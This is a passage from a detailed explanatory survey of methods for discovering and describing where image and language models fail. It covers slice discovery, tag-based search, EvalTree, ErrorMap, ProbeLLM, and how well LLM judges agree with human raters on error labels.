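The researchers then used CLIP to search for photographs that matched each hypothesis. They looked through the 80 best candidates and kept up to 40 that actually matched. For 136 hypotheses they found at least 15 photographs, which they considered enough to test. They then compared the model's accuracy on those photographs with its accuracy on the 100 that best fit a plain description, such as "a photo of broccoli", and required a gap of more than 20 points.

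| Source of the images | Hypotheses that were correct | Images that fit the hypothesis, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino clearly helped. PlaneSpot's advantage over random errors was small enough to be chance. Domino's advantage over PlaneSpot was too, but only just. Even with Domino, about a quarter of the testable hypotheses were wrong. The 35% for random errors may mean that some difficulties are so common that people can spot them in any 20 mistakes.

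The students also found the slices from both algorithms easier to describe than the random errors, but ease of description barely predicted whether a hypothesis was correct. The number of images that fit a hypothesis had a correlation of 0.08 with the size of the performance gap and 0.06 with whether the hypothesis was correct, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Among the hypotheses that fit at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses based on Domino or PlaneSpot. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the selection effect illustrated by the tree example explains this.

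People also described the same pictures differently. All three students gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, including one that showed broccoli on pizza. For 30%, all three descriptions were different. Even 25% is generous, because the researchers counted two descriptions as equivalent if either of two annotators thought they were. (People also disagree about labels for language models' errors.) Disagreement about a slice is less of a problem if somebody tests all three descriptions, since the slice then yields three candidates instead of one.

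Some of the difficulty may come from requiring a single description. In a pilot study, the students could write any description they liked, and they often joined two groups, as in "silhouetted giraffe OR giraffe with striped animal". The researchers did not allow this in the main study because slice discovery methods assume that each slice corresponds to one failure mode.

The percentages depend on how the researchers looked for matching photographs. When they compared each group with all photographs of the object instead of the 100 typical ones, 37% of the hypotheses were correct overall, down from 51%. When they also changed the search to favor photographs that fit the hypothesis better than the object's name, the figure rose to 68%. For Domino's hypotheses, it ranged from 53% to 89%. Domino came first and random errors last every time, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any single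 percentage.

The study covered one model, five classes of familiar objects, and 15 students. Radiologists looking at X-rays might name subtler patterns than the students did, or might disagree even more. The students also could not search for more images to check an idea, which some said they wanted to do. A tool that allowed this might lead to fewer false descriptions of the same slices.

### Why captions often do not fit a cluster

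Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2024) noticed in *PRIME* that captions from methods such as Domino sometimes did not match the images in the cluster. They suspected that the embeddings were part of the cause. Clustering relies on images with a lot in common having embeddings that lie close together, and they tested this on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes.

A pair of images with at least five attributes in common was farther apart than a randomly chosen pair 34% of the time, and a pair with at least seven in common was farther apart 25% of the time. For two randomly chosen pairs, the figure would be 50%. If a model fails on faces that share five particular attributes, those faces are therefore likely to be scattered among others. A cluster large enough to hold them will include many unrelated images, and a caption based on the cluster's average will describe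 the mixture.

PRIME avoids this by never forming clusters. A tagging model lists what it recognizes in every image, such as "grass", "zoo" or "orange". For each class, the program drops the rare tags and then tries every combination of up to four of the rest. A combination S counts as a failure mode if it meets three conditions:

- enough images have all the tags in S (at least 30 in one experiment)
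- the model's accuracy on those images is far below its accuracy on the class (at least 30 percentage points in the same experiment)
- for every tag t in S, accuracy(S without t) ≥ accuracy(S) + b

The last condition requires the set of tags to be *minimal*, meaning that removing any tag must leave a noticeably easier group of images. The researchers usually set b to 10 percentage points for pairs of tags, 5 for triples and 2.5 for sets of four. Without this test, the program could add "sky" or "tree" to a true description and return the longer version as a separate discovery.

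One of the failure modes concerns apes. The model classified about 86% of the ape photographs correctly, but had much more trouble with black apes hanging from branches. On photographs that the program had not used in its search, accuracy fell with each added tag:

| Tags present | Accuracy on unseen ape photographs |
|---|---|
| "black" | 73% |
| "hang" | 70% |
| "branch" | 69% |
| "hang" and "branch" | 56% |
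| "hang" and "black" | 56% |
| "branch" and "black" | 55% |
| "hang", "branch" and "black" | 41% |

Testing on unseen photographs matters because a class with 100 tags has about four million combinations of up to four tags, and some could look like failure modes by chance. Across the dataset that includes the apes, groups with three tags had an average accuracy drop of 27 points on unseen images, so most of the patterns were probably real.

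Rezaei and colleagues also report that PRIME's descriptions fit their images better than Domino's. This is weaker evidence than the test on unseen photographs, because they measured the fit with CLIP-style embeddings and had just found distances between such embeddings unreliable. Tags are also ambiguous. "White" may refer to the fox or to the wall behind it, so a reader who turns the tags into a sentence can introduce an error that the program did not make.

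### Scoring the sentences themselves

A method can return coherent clusters, sentences that fit them, and still no failure modes. Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *What could go wrong?*, therefore treat the sentences as the output to evaluate. They call the task *language-based error explainability*. Given a model, a set of images and a large list of candidate sentences, a method must pick out the sentences that describe failures. The correct answers are

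S* = {s : performance on images that s fits < average performance − β}

If performance is accuracy, these are the sentences with a performance gap larger than β. Write R for the sentences that a method returns. The researchers use four measures:

- The *hardness ratio* is the share of the sentences returned for a cluster that belong to S*.
- The *coverage ratio* is the average share of the cluster's images that each returned sentence fits. It measures how well the words suit the cluster, unlike the coverage of a model's errors.
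- The *true positive rate* is |R ∩ S*| / |S*|, the share of the correct sentences that the method found.
- The *Jaccard index* is |R ∩ S*| / |R ∪ S*|, which also penalizes wrong sentences.

If S* has 10 sentences and a method returns 12, of which 6 are correct, its true positive rate is 60% and its Jaccard index is 6/16, or about 38%.

Csurka and colleagues first split the images into easy and hard ones and cluster each set. The simplest way to describe a hard cluster is to take the sentences closest to its center. This method gave the best coverage ratio, but on some datasets few of the sentences described failures. Although they used no human participants, they agree with Johnson and colleagues that words can fit a group of errors very well without describing where the model fails.

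To address this, they compare each hard cluster with the most similar easy cluster and keep the sentences that fit the hard one better. This can remove correct sentences. For example, they tested a model that labels every part of a street scene and was trained only on clear daytime images of European cities. It did badly at night, but on one dataset the nearest easy clusters also contained night scenes, so the comparison removed "taken at night".

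The same experiments show that a description can be true on one test set and false on another, even for the same model. Fog counted as a failure on two of the three sets of street scenes but not on the third, which consisted of images taken in fog, rain, snow or darkness. A gap is measured relative to the average for the test set, so fog would count as a failure on the third set only if the model did worse in fog than in the other bad conditions. A report that a model "fails in fog" should therefore describe the other images in the test set.

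All these measures depend on the list of candidates. For street scenes the researchers wrote 148 sentences themselves, and a failure that none of them mentions would not count as missed. A language model produced a longer list of 1,016 sentences, but many were near-duplicates, such as "taken at night" and "mesmerizing moonlight". For some clusters of ordinary photographs, the difficulty lay in the images rather than the list, and the researchers found that even a person would struggle to say what the images had in common beyond the object itself.

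### Testing hypotheses and using the model's own concepts

A list of tags can't express how things relate to each other. "Bicycle", "person" and "occluded" could mean that a person hides the bicycle or that the bicycle hides the person. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses whole sentences instead. A language model generates hypotheses about what might make the task hard, and generates more from captions of regions in the actual images. A vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input, then scores each region from 0 to 1 for how well the hypothesis fits.

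GH-ESD keeps a hypothesis if errors become more common as the score rises. This avoids a sharp line between matching and non-matching images, and uses successes as well as errors. The method accepted "dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" but rejected the plausible "very distant cars" because errors did not rise consistently with the score. It uses the steepest rise among many small ranges of scores, so it could accept a hypothesis because of a chance rise in one range. But a stricter version, which used rank correlation and corrected for the number of hypotheses, performed about equally well.

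To evaluate the method, three computer vision researchers studied the errors of several models and defined 42 failure modes in words, half of them for object detection. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching images to the definitions. On the detection half, GH-ESD returned 102 sentences. HiBug2, a method that combines tags, returned 3,666 combinations:

| Method | Descriptions returned | Share related to a known failure mode | Known failure modes found |
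|---|---|---|---|
| GH-ESD | 102 | 74% | 90% |
| HiBug2 | 3,666 | 36% | 71% |

Zhang and colleagues also measured *precision at 10*, a common metric in the field, which here is the share of the ten images best fitting a description that belong to the right failure mode. It averaged 73% for GH-ESD and 63% for HiBug2.

These figures cover only errors that experts had already put into words, because the researchers created a clean test by replacing every prediction outside the 42 failure modes with the correct answer. They therefore do not show that sentences can describe 90% of a model's errors. A separate experiment gives better evidence that the sentences are useful. Zhang and colleagues took the hypothesis "bicycle partially occluded by a person", found the training images that matched it, and gave them extra weight in further training. The detector's score for bicycles rose from 27.2 to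 33.6 out of 100, compared with 28.6 after further training on all bicycle images equally.

None of these methods shows that the model itself uses the concept in the description. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object in *CB-SLICE* that the words come from a separate language or captioning model, which may have its own biases. In one of their examples, Domino's method of choosing words attributed errors on photographs of women to "man".

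CB-SLICE works on *concept bottleneck models*, networks that first predict a set of named concepts and then use only those predictions to choose a label. Such a model might predict "webbed feet" and "lake" before it answers "waterbird". CB-SLICE changes one concept at a time, from present to absent or the reverse, and measures how much the final answer changes. It keeps the concepts with the largest effect, clusters the errors by the model's predictions for those concepts, and describes each cluster by the concepts that most strongly determine which errors belong to it.

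The resulting descriptions come closer to identifying a cause. Waterbirds is a dataset that mostly shows land birds on land and waterbirds on water. The model correctly classified about 80% of the land birds in front of water, so the background alone doesn't explain its failures. CB-SLICE found a slice in which the model had also wrongly predicted "medium size", and 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were waterbirds. In another test, in which a model added two handwritten digits, CB-SLICE revealed that the model was reading certain 3s on the right as 2s, an error the researchers had not planted.

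On four datasets with known weak slices, CB-SLICE had a precision at 10 between 0.78 and 1.00, while Domino scored between 0.41 and 0.86 on the same models. Scores from different papers are hard to compare, however. Zhang and colleagues report 1.00 for Domino on Waterbirds, but Konforti and colleagues measured only 0.53 on an ordinary network. Konforti and colleagues had deliberately replaced the standard validation images, in which birds and backgrounds are no longer correlated, with a sample of the training data. CB-SLICE also needs a concept bottleneck model and good labels for every concept that might matter, which limits where it can be used.

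Medical records can also supply the words. Liu and colleagues extended Domino to chest X-rays with their written reports and technical data, and looked for words that were more common in the reports of misclassified images. In one experiment, they had planted wrong labels on frontal X-rays in the training data, and the word "portable" stood out. Portable machines take frontal X-rays, so the word was relevant to the right images. But a hospital that took it literally might inspect its portable machines when the problem was the labels.

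### More descriptions than anyone can read

Researchers can search for an image generator's failures without a fixed test set, because they can write any prompt they like. In *Failure Atlas*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined each of 758 things to depict with up to two of 437 attributes, such as colors, materials and actions, which gave about 7.4 million possible prompts. For each prompt it tries, their system, FailureAtlas, generates 25 images and has a vision-language model answer multiple-choice questions about them. A prompt counts as a failing slice if fewer than 80% of the answers match the prompt.

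Once a prompt fails, the system skips every longer version of it. If the generator can't draw a screwdriver, there is no need to try a red one. The rule serves the same purpose as PRIME's test for minimal tags, and it also makes the search affordable. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator, the system tried 439,467 prompts and found 247,430 failing slices:

| Prompt | Tried | Failing |
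|---|---|---|
| A thing alone | 758 | 162 |
| A thing with one attribute | 134,816 | 113,418 |
| A thing with two attributes | 303,893 | 133,850 |

Some of these failures are probably errors by the judge. Its answers matched people's 96% of the time for things but only about 85% of the time for attributes, which leaves little room above a threshold of 80%. Even if a fifth of the list were wrong, nearly 200,000 failures would remain.

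A broader sentence can replace many entries, but it loses most of the detail. "The prompt asks for one thing with one attribute" has a failure rate of 84% and covers 46% of the failing slices. It counts as a correct description by the 20-point standard of Johnson and colleagues, since the failure rate over all the prompts tried was 56%. But a user can't tell from it which of those prompts will work. The 28-point gap is partly due to the search, which had already removed many of the hardest two-attribute prompts.

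The list has more structure than that. Chen and colleagues trained a small network to predict a prompt's success rate from embeddings of its words, and used it to choose which prompts to try next. With it, they found 10,000 failures among the two-attribute prompts in about 12,500 attempts, although only 44% of all the prompts tried at that level failed. They also noticed that if the generator fails to show a thing in one kind of vigorous motion, it often fails with other kinds. Observations like this could shorten the list, but FailureAtlas does not look for them, and the predictor outputs a number instead of a sentence.

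Each entry is clear on its own. For example, Stable Diffusion 1.5 has trouble with a dusty chopstick, a sitting zebra and a person bending down. But at ten seconds per entry, a person would need about 690 hours, or 17 weeks of full-time work, to read the whole list. The list for SDXL Turbo, a more capable generator, is even longer, at 439,942 entries, because that model fails less often on simple prompts, so the search goes on to try many more complicated ones.

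## Naming the weaknesses of language models

A useful description of a model's weaknesses has to be more detailed than a single test score but less detailed than a list of hundreds of thousands of failing prompts. On MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, Zeng and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly answered 75.1% of the questions about counting combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those that apply trigonometry to geometric relationships. The model's overall score would not show this difference.

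A label for a weakness can describe the task the model failed ("trigonometry") or the manner in which it failed ("the model dropped a condition stated in the question"). A task label describes inputs, so an overseer can apply it before the model answers, and its failure rate is the share of matching questions the model gets wrong. An overseer can apply a manner label only after the model answers, because it describes the output. The failure rate for a manner label is meaningless, since the label fits only wrong answers and the rate is always 100%. It is more useful to check whether different people who read the same wrong answer would choose the same manner label.

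Experts can write both kinds of label by hand. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) sorts published findings by the kind of reasoning involved, such as social or logical, and by the kind of failure. For example, it classes a failure as a lack of robustness if the model answers a question well but does poorly on a slightly reworded version. Several recent methods use language models to write the labels instead, which makes it practical to label thousands of errors.

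### Finding weak tasks with EvalTree

EvalTree produces task labels. It starts from a benchmark and a record of which questions the model got right, and works in five steps:

1. A language model reads each question with its correct solution and writes a phrase for the skill that the question requires, such as "calculating probabilities by comparing areas".
2. The program embeds these phrases and sorts them into groups with k-means. It tries every number of groups from 2 to 10, keeps the number that separates the groups most cleanly, and splits each group again in the same way until no split helps. The result is a tree of groups, or *nodes*, with the whole benchmark at the top and single questions at the bottom.
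3. Working upward from the bottom, a language model summarizes the phrases under each node in one broader phrase.
4. The program tests whether the model's accuracy at each node is significantly below a threshold, τ, that the user chooses.
5. It extracts the weak nodes, and their phrases become the list of weaknesses.

The test in the fourth step asks how likely a result as bad as the observed one would be if the model's true accuracy were τ. For a node with n questions, of which the model got k right, this probability is

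P = Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) × τʲ × (1 − τ)ⁿ⁻ʲ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j questions out of n. The node counts as weak if P is below 0.05. With a threshold of 40%, a node with 50 questions is weak if the model got at most 13 of them right, which is 26%. A node with 10 questions is weak only if the model got at most one right, because a small group can easily do badly by chance.

The extraction rule in the fifth step controls how specific the labels are. Starting from the top, the program takes a weak node only if all its children with at least 20 questions are also weak. Suppose a model handles basic arithmetic operations well but does so badly on abstract algebra that its overall algebra score is weak. "Algebra" then fails the rule, so the program looks further down and reports "abstract algebra". After taking a node, the program ignores everything beneath it, so no question counts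 toward two weaknesses.

EvalTree uses the model's results only in the last two steps, whereas Domino uses the errors to form its groups. Each EvalTree node therefore contains successes as well as failures, which avoids the mistake of blaming trees for missed stop signs after seeing only the misses. But EvalTree can find only weaknesses that correspond to skills. If a model failed whenever a question included an irrelevant sentence, those failures would be scattered over the whole tree and might not make any node look weak.

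A large tree also has many nodes, some of which will pass the test by luck. Zeng and colleagues do not correct for this, but suggest allowing for it when choosing τ. They checked the weak nodes on questions the program had not used to find them, and the model's accuracy was generally below τ. Weak nodes from MATH also tended to pick out questions in a separate benchmark, CollegeMath, that the same models often got wrong.

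### Whether the named weaknesses are real

Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with two other methods on their three criteria: low performance, good coverage and a suitable level of detail. *TextDiff*, a version of the proposer-verifier method, has GPT-4o read 50 failed and 50 successful questions and suggest 20 weaknesses. *QualEval* has a language model list 20 skills for the whole benchmark, assigns each question to two of them, and reports the skills with the lowest accuracy.

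To test the first criterion, the researchers had a language model decide which unseen questions each label fitted, then measured performance on those. They did this on MATH and on 10,000 prompts from WildChat, where a judge model compared the answers of two small chatbots. For lists of any minimum length from 1 to 20, the weaknesses that EvalTree named had the lowest average performance. The individual labels were more mixed. The following examples come from lists of ten weaknesses for Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model whose overall accuracy on the MATH test questions was 48.7%:

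| Weakness named | Method | Accuracy on matching questions | Performance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial equations and their complex roots | EvalTree | 16.7% | 32 points |
| Recursive relationships and sequences in combinatorial problems | EvalTree | 25.0% | 24 points |
| Numbers in different numeral systems | EvalTree | 46.5% | 2 points |
| Complex trigonometric equations and identities | TextDiff | 11.1% | 38 points |
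| Matrices and determinants | TextDiff | 60.0% | −11 points |
| Logical reasoning and problem-solving strategies | QualEval | 48.9% | 0 points |

The model did better on matrices than on mathematics in general, so the label that listed matrices as a weakness was wrong on the test questions. "Logical reasoning and problem-solving strategies" is so broad that a user learns nothing from it beyond the overall score. The skill in EvalTree's label about numeral systems was barely a weakness. Some groups may be tiny, since 60.0% could mean three right answers out of five, so the averages are more reliable than any one row.

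Coverage is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of a real model's weaknesses. The researchers therefore invented a model and planted ten weaknesses in it. One was solving polynomial equations with Vieta's formulas, which connect an equation's coefficients to its solutions. The invented model's chance of answering a question correctly was

0.7 × dᵐ

where m is the number of planted weaknesses that the question involves, and d sets how severe they are. With d = 0.2, the chance is 70% for a question that involves none of them, 14% for one that involves one, and 2.8% for one that involves two.

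Each method then tried to recover the planted weaknesses from the simulated results. *Precision* is the share of questions under a named weakness that involve a planted one, averaged over the named weaknesses. *Recall* is the share of questions under a planted weakness that at least one named weakness also covers, averaged over the planted ones. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For lists of ten weaknesses on MATH, with d = 0.2, the results were:

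| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalTree | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| TextDiff | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| QualEval | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

TextDiff and QualEval covered nearly everything because their labels were broad. QualEval, for example, named linear, polynomial and quadratic equations in general, while EvalTree named Vieta's formulas. This test, like the one for GH-ESD, included only weaknesses that someone had already put into words. The same small language model also wrote EvalTree's skill phrases and decided which questions matched each label, and people might have matched them differently.

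A training experiment depends less on such judgments because it measures whether a model answers more questions correctly. The researchers had a language model write 128 practice problems aimed at the nine weaknesses EvalTree had found in Llama 3.1 8B, then trained Llama on them. Its accuracy on MATH rose from 48.7% to 52.4%, about 2.5 times the gain from the same number of problems aimed at mathematics in general. On DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming, the same approach raised another model's accuracy from 29.2% to 36.9%. Problems aimed at the weaknesses named by TextDiff or QualEval helped less. The labels may not account for the whole gain, because the model that wrote the problems was also given five example questions from the weak group each time.

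A task label can also be accurate and still be misleading about what went wrong. Zeng and colleagues applied EvalTree to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. GPT-4 ranked well below much weaker chatbots on a group of prompts labeled as requiring "inclusive, ethical, and strategic communication". An automatic filter flagged about 20% of these prompts as toxic, compared with 5% across the site. When one answer to a prompt in this group was toxic and the other was not, voters preferred the toxic one 87% of the time. The non-toxic answer was often a refusal. The label correctly identified where GPT-4 lost votes, but someone had to read the answers to learn that it lost them partly because it refused.

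### Naming the manner of failing

Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, argue that a model can fail a reasoning question because it miscalculated, misread the question or formatted the answer wrongly. They argue that sorting failures by question cannot separate these causes. Their method, ErrorMap, has a language model examine each wrong answer alongside the question, the reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct answers from other models. The model lists what a correct solution needs, checks the wrong answer against each item, and writes a short label for the first major error. A language model then groups these labels into categories, revises the categories as it reads more labels, and assigns each error to exactly one. ErrorMap can also divide a category into subcategories the same way.

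In one example, a model had to find all positive whole numbers a, b and c for which a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001. The only solutions are the three orderings of 10, 10 and 1. The model found all three but gave only one as its final answer, and ErrorMap labeled the error "Incomplete solution set". In another example, a user asked what the drug Tasmar contains, and GPT-4o named the active ingredient and explained what the drug treats but left out the inactive ingredients. ErrorMap's categories put both failures under "Missing Required Element", while sorting them by task would put one under algebra and the other under medicine.

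The researchers ran ErrorMap on about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets, which covered general knowledge, mathematics, medicine, tables, programming and the use of software tools. The result, ErrorAtlas, has 17 main categories. These were the five most common:

| Category | Share of the sampled errors |
|---|---|
| Missing Required Element | 15.6% |
| Specification Misinterpretation | 11.5% |
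| Logical Reasoning Error | 9.1% |
| Incorrect Identification | 9.0% |
| Computation Error | 8.5% |

Missing elements occurred in 82 of the 83 models and 31 of the 35 datasets, yet Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found little earlier research on the problem. On three benchmarks known for demanding hard reasoning or specialist knowledge, they counted about 44% of the errors as slips that had little to do with reasoning, such as miscalculating, miscounting or leaving something out. A low score on such a benchmark is therefore weaker evidence of poor reasoning than it seems.

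The share of each error type depends heavily on the choice of datasets. Logical reasoning errors made up 9% of the whole sample but 35% of the errors on those three benchmarks. Many of the models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, are old, and newer ones may make a different mix of errors.

The evidence that ErrorMap assigns the right labels comes mostly from other language models. When a judge model chose between the category ErrorMap had assigned and a random one, it picked the assigned category 92% of the time. This test is easy, because guessing would score 50% and a random category is often obviously wrong. The results were less reassuring when the researchers reworded the instructions, ran the first stage again, and compared 100 pairs of labels for the same errors by hand. The labels were compatible in 75 pairs, although one was often narrower than the other, and named different errors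 in 25. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge that error categories are "inherently soft". For example, a model that writes that messenger RNA carries amino acids to the ribosome may have a fact wrong or may have confused the roles of two molecules.

*Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) compared a model's explanations of robot failures with explanations experts had already written. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was given videos of robots failing at kitchen tasks and asked to explain why they had failed. According to a judge model, its explanation matched the expert's in 76% of the simulated videos but only 57% of the real ones.

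### Searching for new failures and grouping them

ErrorMap can label only the failures that existing benchmarks contain. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that writes new questions to find more failures. The program uses Monte Carlo tree search to build a tree in which each new question grows out of an earlier one. It either looks for a topic unlike those already covered or makes small changes to an existing question, such as replacing a name. It can search the web and run code to find the correct answer.

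To decide which earlier question, v, to build on, ProbeLLM gives each candidate the score

(share of follow-up questions that the model failed) + β × √(log N(u) / N(v))

where N(v) is the number of follow-ups tried so far from v and the questions beneath it, N(u) is the same count for the question from which v grew, and β sets how much the program favors neglected candidates. Suppose N(u) is 20 and β is 1. A candidate with 9 failures in 15 follow-ups scores 0.60 + 0.45 = 1.05, and one with 2 failures in 4 scores 0.50 + 0.87 = 1.37. The program picks the second, although its failure rate is lower, because it has explored it less.

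Huang and colleagues define a failure mode by how the model fails as well as by what the question is about. Ordinary embeddings of the questions would group the failures by topic, so ProbeLLM adds a written description of the error to each question before embedding it. It then looks for dense clusters and leaves out failures that fit none of them. To describe each cluster, ProbeLLM gives a language model a few typical failures and some from the cluster's edge, each paired with a similar question that the tested model answered correctly. The correctly answered questions help prevent descriptions that are too broad, such as "questions about chemistry" for a model that fails only when it has to convert units.

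The researchers applied ProbeLLM to 12 models, starting from questions in five benchmarks. For four of the models, they compared clusters of the failures ProbeLLM found with clusters of failures from the benchmarks themselves. The benchmark failures formed 2 to 6 clusters per model, averaging 25 to 114 failures each, while ProbeLLM's formed 10 to 19 clusters, averaging 11 to 14 failures each. Having more clusters does not necessarily mean there are more real failure modes, since splitting one cluster in two would also raise the count. But when the researchers clustered equal numbers of failures from both sources together, many clusters contained only failures that ProbeLLM had found.

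Readers rated the descriptions highly for faithfulness, specificity and usefulness, but such ratings can't replace measuring the failure rate on new questions. The clusters also partly reflect topics, because the embedding includes the question. In newer models from OpenAI and Mistral, failures were concentrated in fewer, tighter clusters. Huang and colleagues give the example of "Hyperfine Splitting", which is a topic in atomic physics rather than a type of error.

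Across five models, the share of failures that ProbeLLM left unclustered ranged from 32% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. ErrorAtlas left only about 5% of its errors outside its 17 categories. The difference probably has more to do with the methods than with the models. ErrorMap uses a language model to find the best category for every error, and a category as broad as "Logical Reasoning Error" fits many errors. ProbeLLM forms a cluster only when several failures closely resemble one another, so an unclustered failure may still belong to a pattern for which the search found too few examples.

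### Testing one error label

Percentages such as those in ErrorAtlas mean little if another careful reader would label the same errors differently. Beesetty (2026) investigated this in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, which began as a study of "Compositional Collapse", a failure in which the model identifies a necessary part of the problem, such as a rate that changes partway through, but later drops or misapplies it. Beesetty gave twelve models 22 school-level word problems built from only eight templates. Each problem appeared in up to nine languages, and the full set covered eleven. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 judged each answer and looked for evidence of several kinds of error. Collapse appeared to be the most common failure in all twelve models.

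That finding depended on the order in which the classifier tested for the categories. Of the 1,546 wrong answers, 50.1% showed evidence of more than one kind of error, almost always Collapse together with "Reasoning Drift", in which the early steps are correct and a later mistake spreads through the rest. The classifier gave each answer only one label, the first that fitted. It labelled 76.4% of the failures as Collapse when it tested for Collapse first, but only 26.4% when it tested for it last. Testing for Drift before Collapse made Drift the most common label for eleven of the twelve models. ErrorAtlas also allows only one category per error, so its ranking may depend on similar choices.

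Beesetty then compared the judge with people. Native speakers of the eleven languages, one for each, read 179 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. They decided whether each answer was correct. For the wrong ones, they also decided whether the model had picked up on an important detail but later left it out or used it wrongly. Their verdicts on the 142 answers that they considered wrong compare with the judge's as follows:

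| | Native speaker: Collapse | Native speaker: not Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: Collapse | 38 | 56 |
| Judge: not Collapse | 14 | 34 |

The judge and the native speakers agreed on 38 + 34 = 72 answers, or 50.7%. But two raters who applied the label at random would also agree fairly often. *Cohen's kappa*, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

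Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The judge found Collapse in 66.2% of these answers and the native speakers in 36.6%. By chance, both would say yes 0.662 × 0.366 = 24.2% of the time and both would say no 0.338 × 0.634 = 21.4% of the time, for a total of 45.7% (added before rounding). They actually agreed on 50.7% of the answers, so kappa is (0.507 − 0.457) / (1 − 0.457), or about 0.093. On whether the answer was correct, kappa was 0.932, which shows that the judge and the native speakers understood the answers in much the same way, but they agreed little more than chance would predict on which ones showed Collapse.

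To check whether the label was too vague for anyone to apply, Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language rate the same 142 answers. The second group marked 21 as unclear. On the other 121, the two groups agreed at a kappa of 0.659, while neither agreed with the judge at more than 0.094. So people could apply the label fairly consistently, and the problem was the judge or its instructions.

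The instructions were the main problem. The judge's definition covered parts of the problem that the model had "noticed or invented", while the native speakers' covered only parts that it had noticed. The judge also had to look for every kind of error in every answer, which may have encouraged it to find some, and it had no worked example. When Beesetty gave the same model the native speakers' instructions word for word, its kappa with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636 on the 106 answers that both could decide. It found Collapse in 44% of the answers, close to the 41% to 42% that the people found. The experiment changed all the instructions at once, so it does not show which difference mattered most.

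Checking the judge against another model would not have exposed the fault. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, given the judge's original instructions, agreed with the judge at 0.333 but with the two groups of native speakers at only 0.064 and 0.090. This is a reason for caution about ErrorMap's 92%, which also comes from one language model checking another.

Some of the judge's "collapses" came from errors in the benchmark. In one pair of problems, a man's dogs each had "13 puppies with spots", and the correct share of spotted puppies was 89%. The Bengali and Chinese translations omitted the spots, which made 11% the right answer to the question as written. All twelve models scored zero on these versions. The judge applied the Collapse label to 27 of the 32 answers, while the two groups of native speakers applied it to 4 and 8. Across the whole sample, the judge applied the label 1.81 times as often as the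 first group of native speakers. The ratio fell to 1.17 without the set of problems that included this pair, but kappa was still only 0.180.

The study used eight problem templates, one error label and one original set of instructions, so it cannot establish how often published error labels have such faults. Even the agreement between people may depend on the example that both groups saw in their instructions. However, other researchers could run one of the checks with almost no effort, because reordering a classifier's tests requires no new answers or judgments.

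## Whether errors follow human categories

A label that everyone applies in the same way may still be little help in identifying where a model fails. One test is to use such labels to predict the model's errors on unseen questions. If the model's failure regions match human concepts, labels that people can apply should predict its errors about as well as any other predictor does. If a predictor that doesn't need words does much better, the gap measures how much the labels miss.

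Comparing human labels with another predictor of a model's errors can mislead in both directions. If the labels predict less well, it may only be because they were poorly chosen, and better ones would close the gap. Labels may also match the other predictor only because it is weak. Where errors vary from one try to the next, no predictor can be perfect, so labels with a modest score may still capture everything predictable about the errors.

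The usual score is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability of success to a random question the model got right than to a random question it got wrong, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. For a yes-or-no label, the AUROC equals the score that Zhong and colleagues calculated from random pairs of texts, so "snow" would again score 0.64 in the stop-sign example.

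### Eighteen scales for what a question demands

The best evidence that human labels can pass this test comes from Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote 18 scales for rating what a question demands. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning or understanding other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two rate how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. A separate nineteenth measure is how hard the answer is to guess, which is 75% for a question with four options.

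Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or more", with a written description and three example questions for every level. A classic psychology test asks where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away. That question might rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. As a rule of thumb, with each step up a level, about a tenth as many people can answer the question.

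"Needs graduate-level knowledge of natural science" can therefore describe a failure region, if people agree on which questions it fits. Five of the researchers rated 50 questions on each scale, with three people rating each question. Their agreement ranged from 0.70 to 0.91 on an index where 0 means random ratings, 1 means identical ratings, and anything above 0.7 counts as good. They had helped to develop the scales, so they probably applied them more consistently than strangers would. They discussed their larger disagreements before settling on final ratings, and the language model GPT-4o's agreement with those ratings ranged from 0.75 to 0.94. A person usually took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on one scale, so rating a single question on all 18 would take about 11 to 22 minutes. Because this was too slow for the full set of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, GPT-4o rated them.

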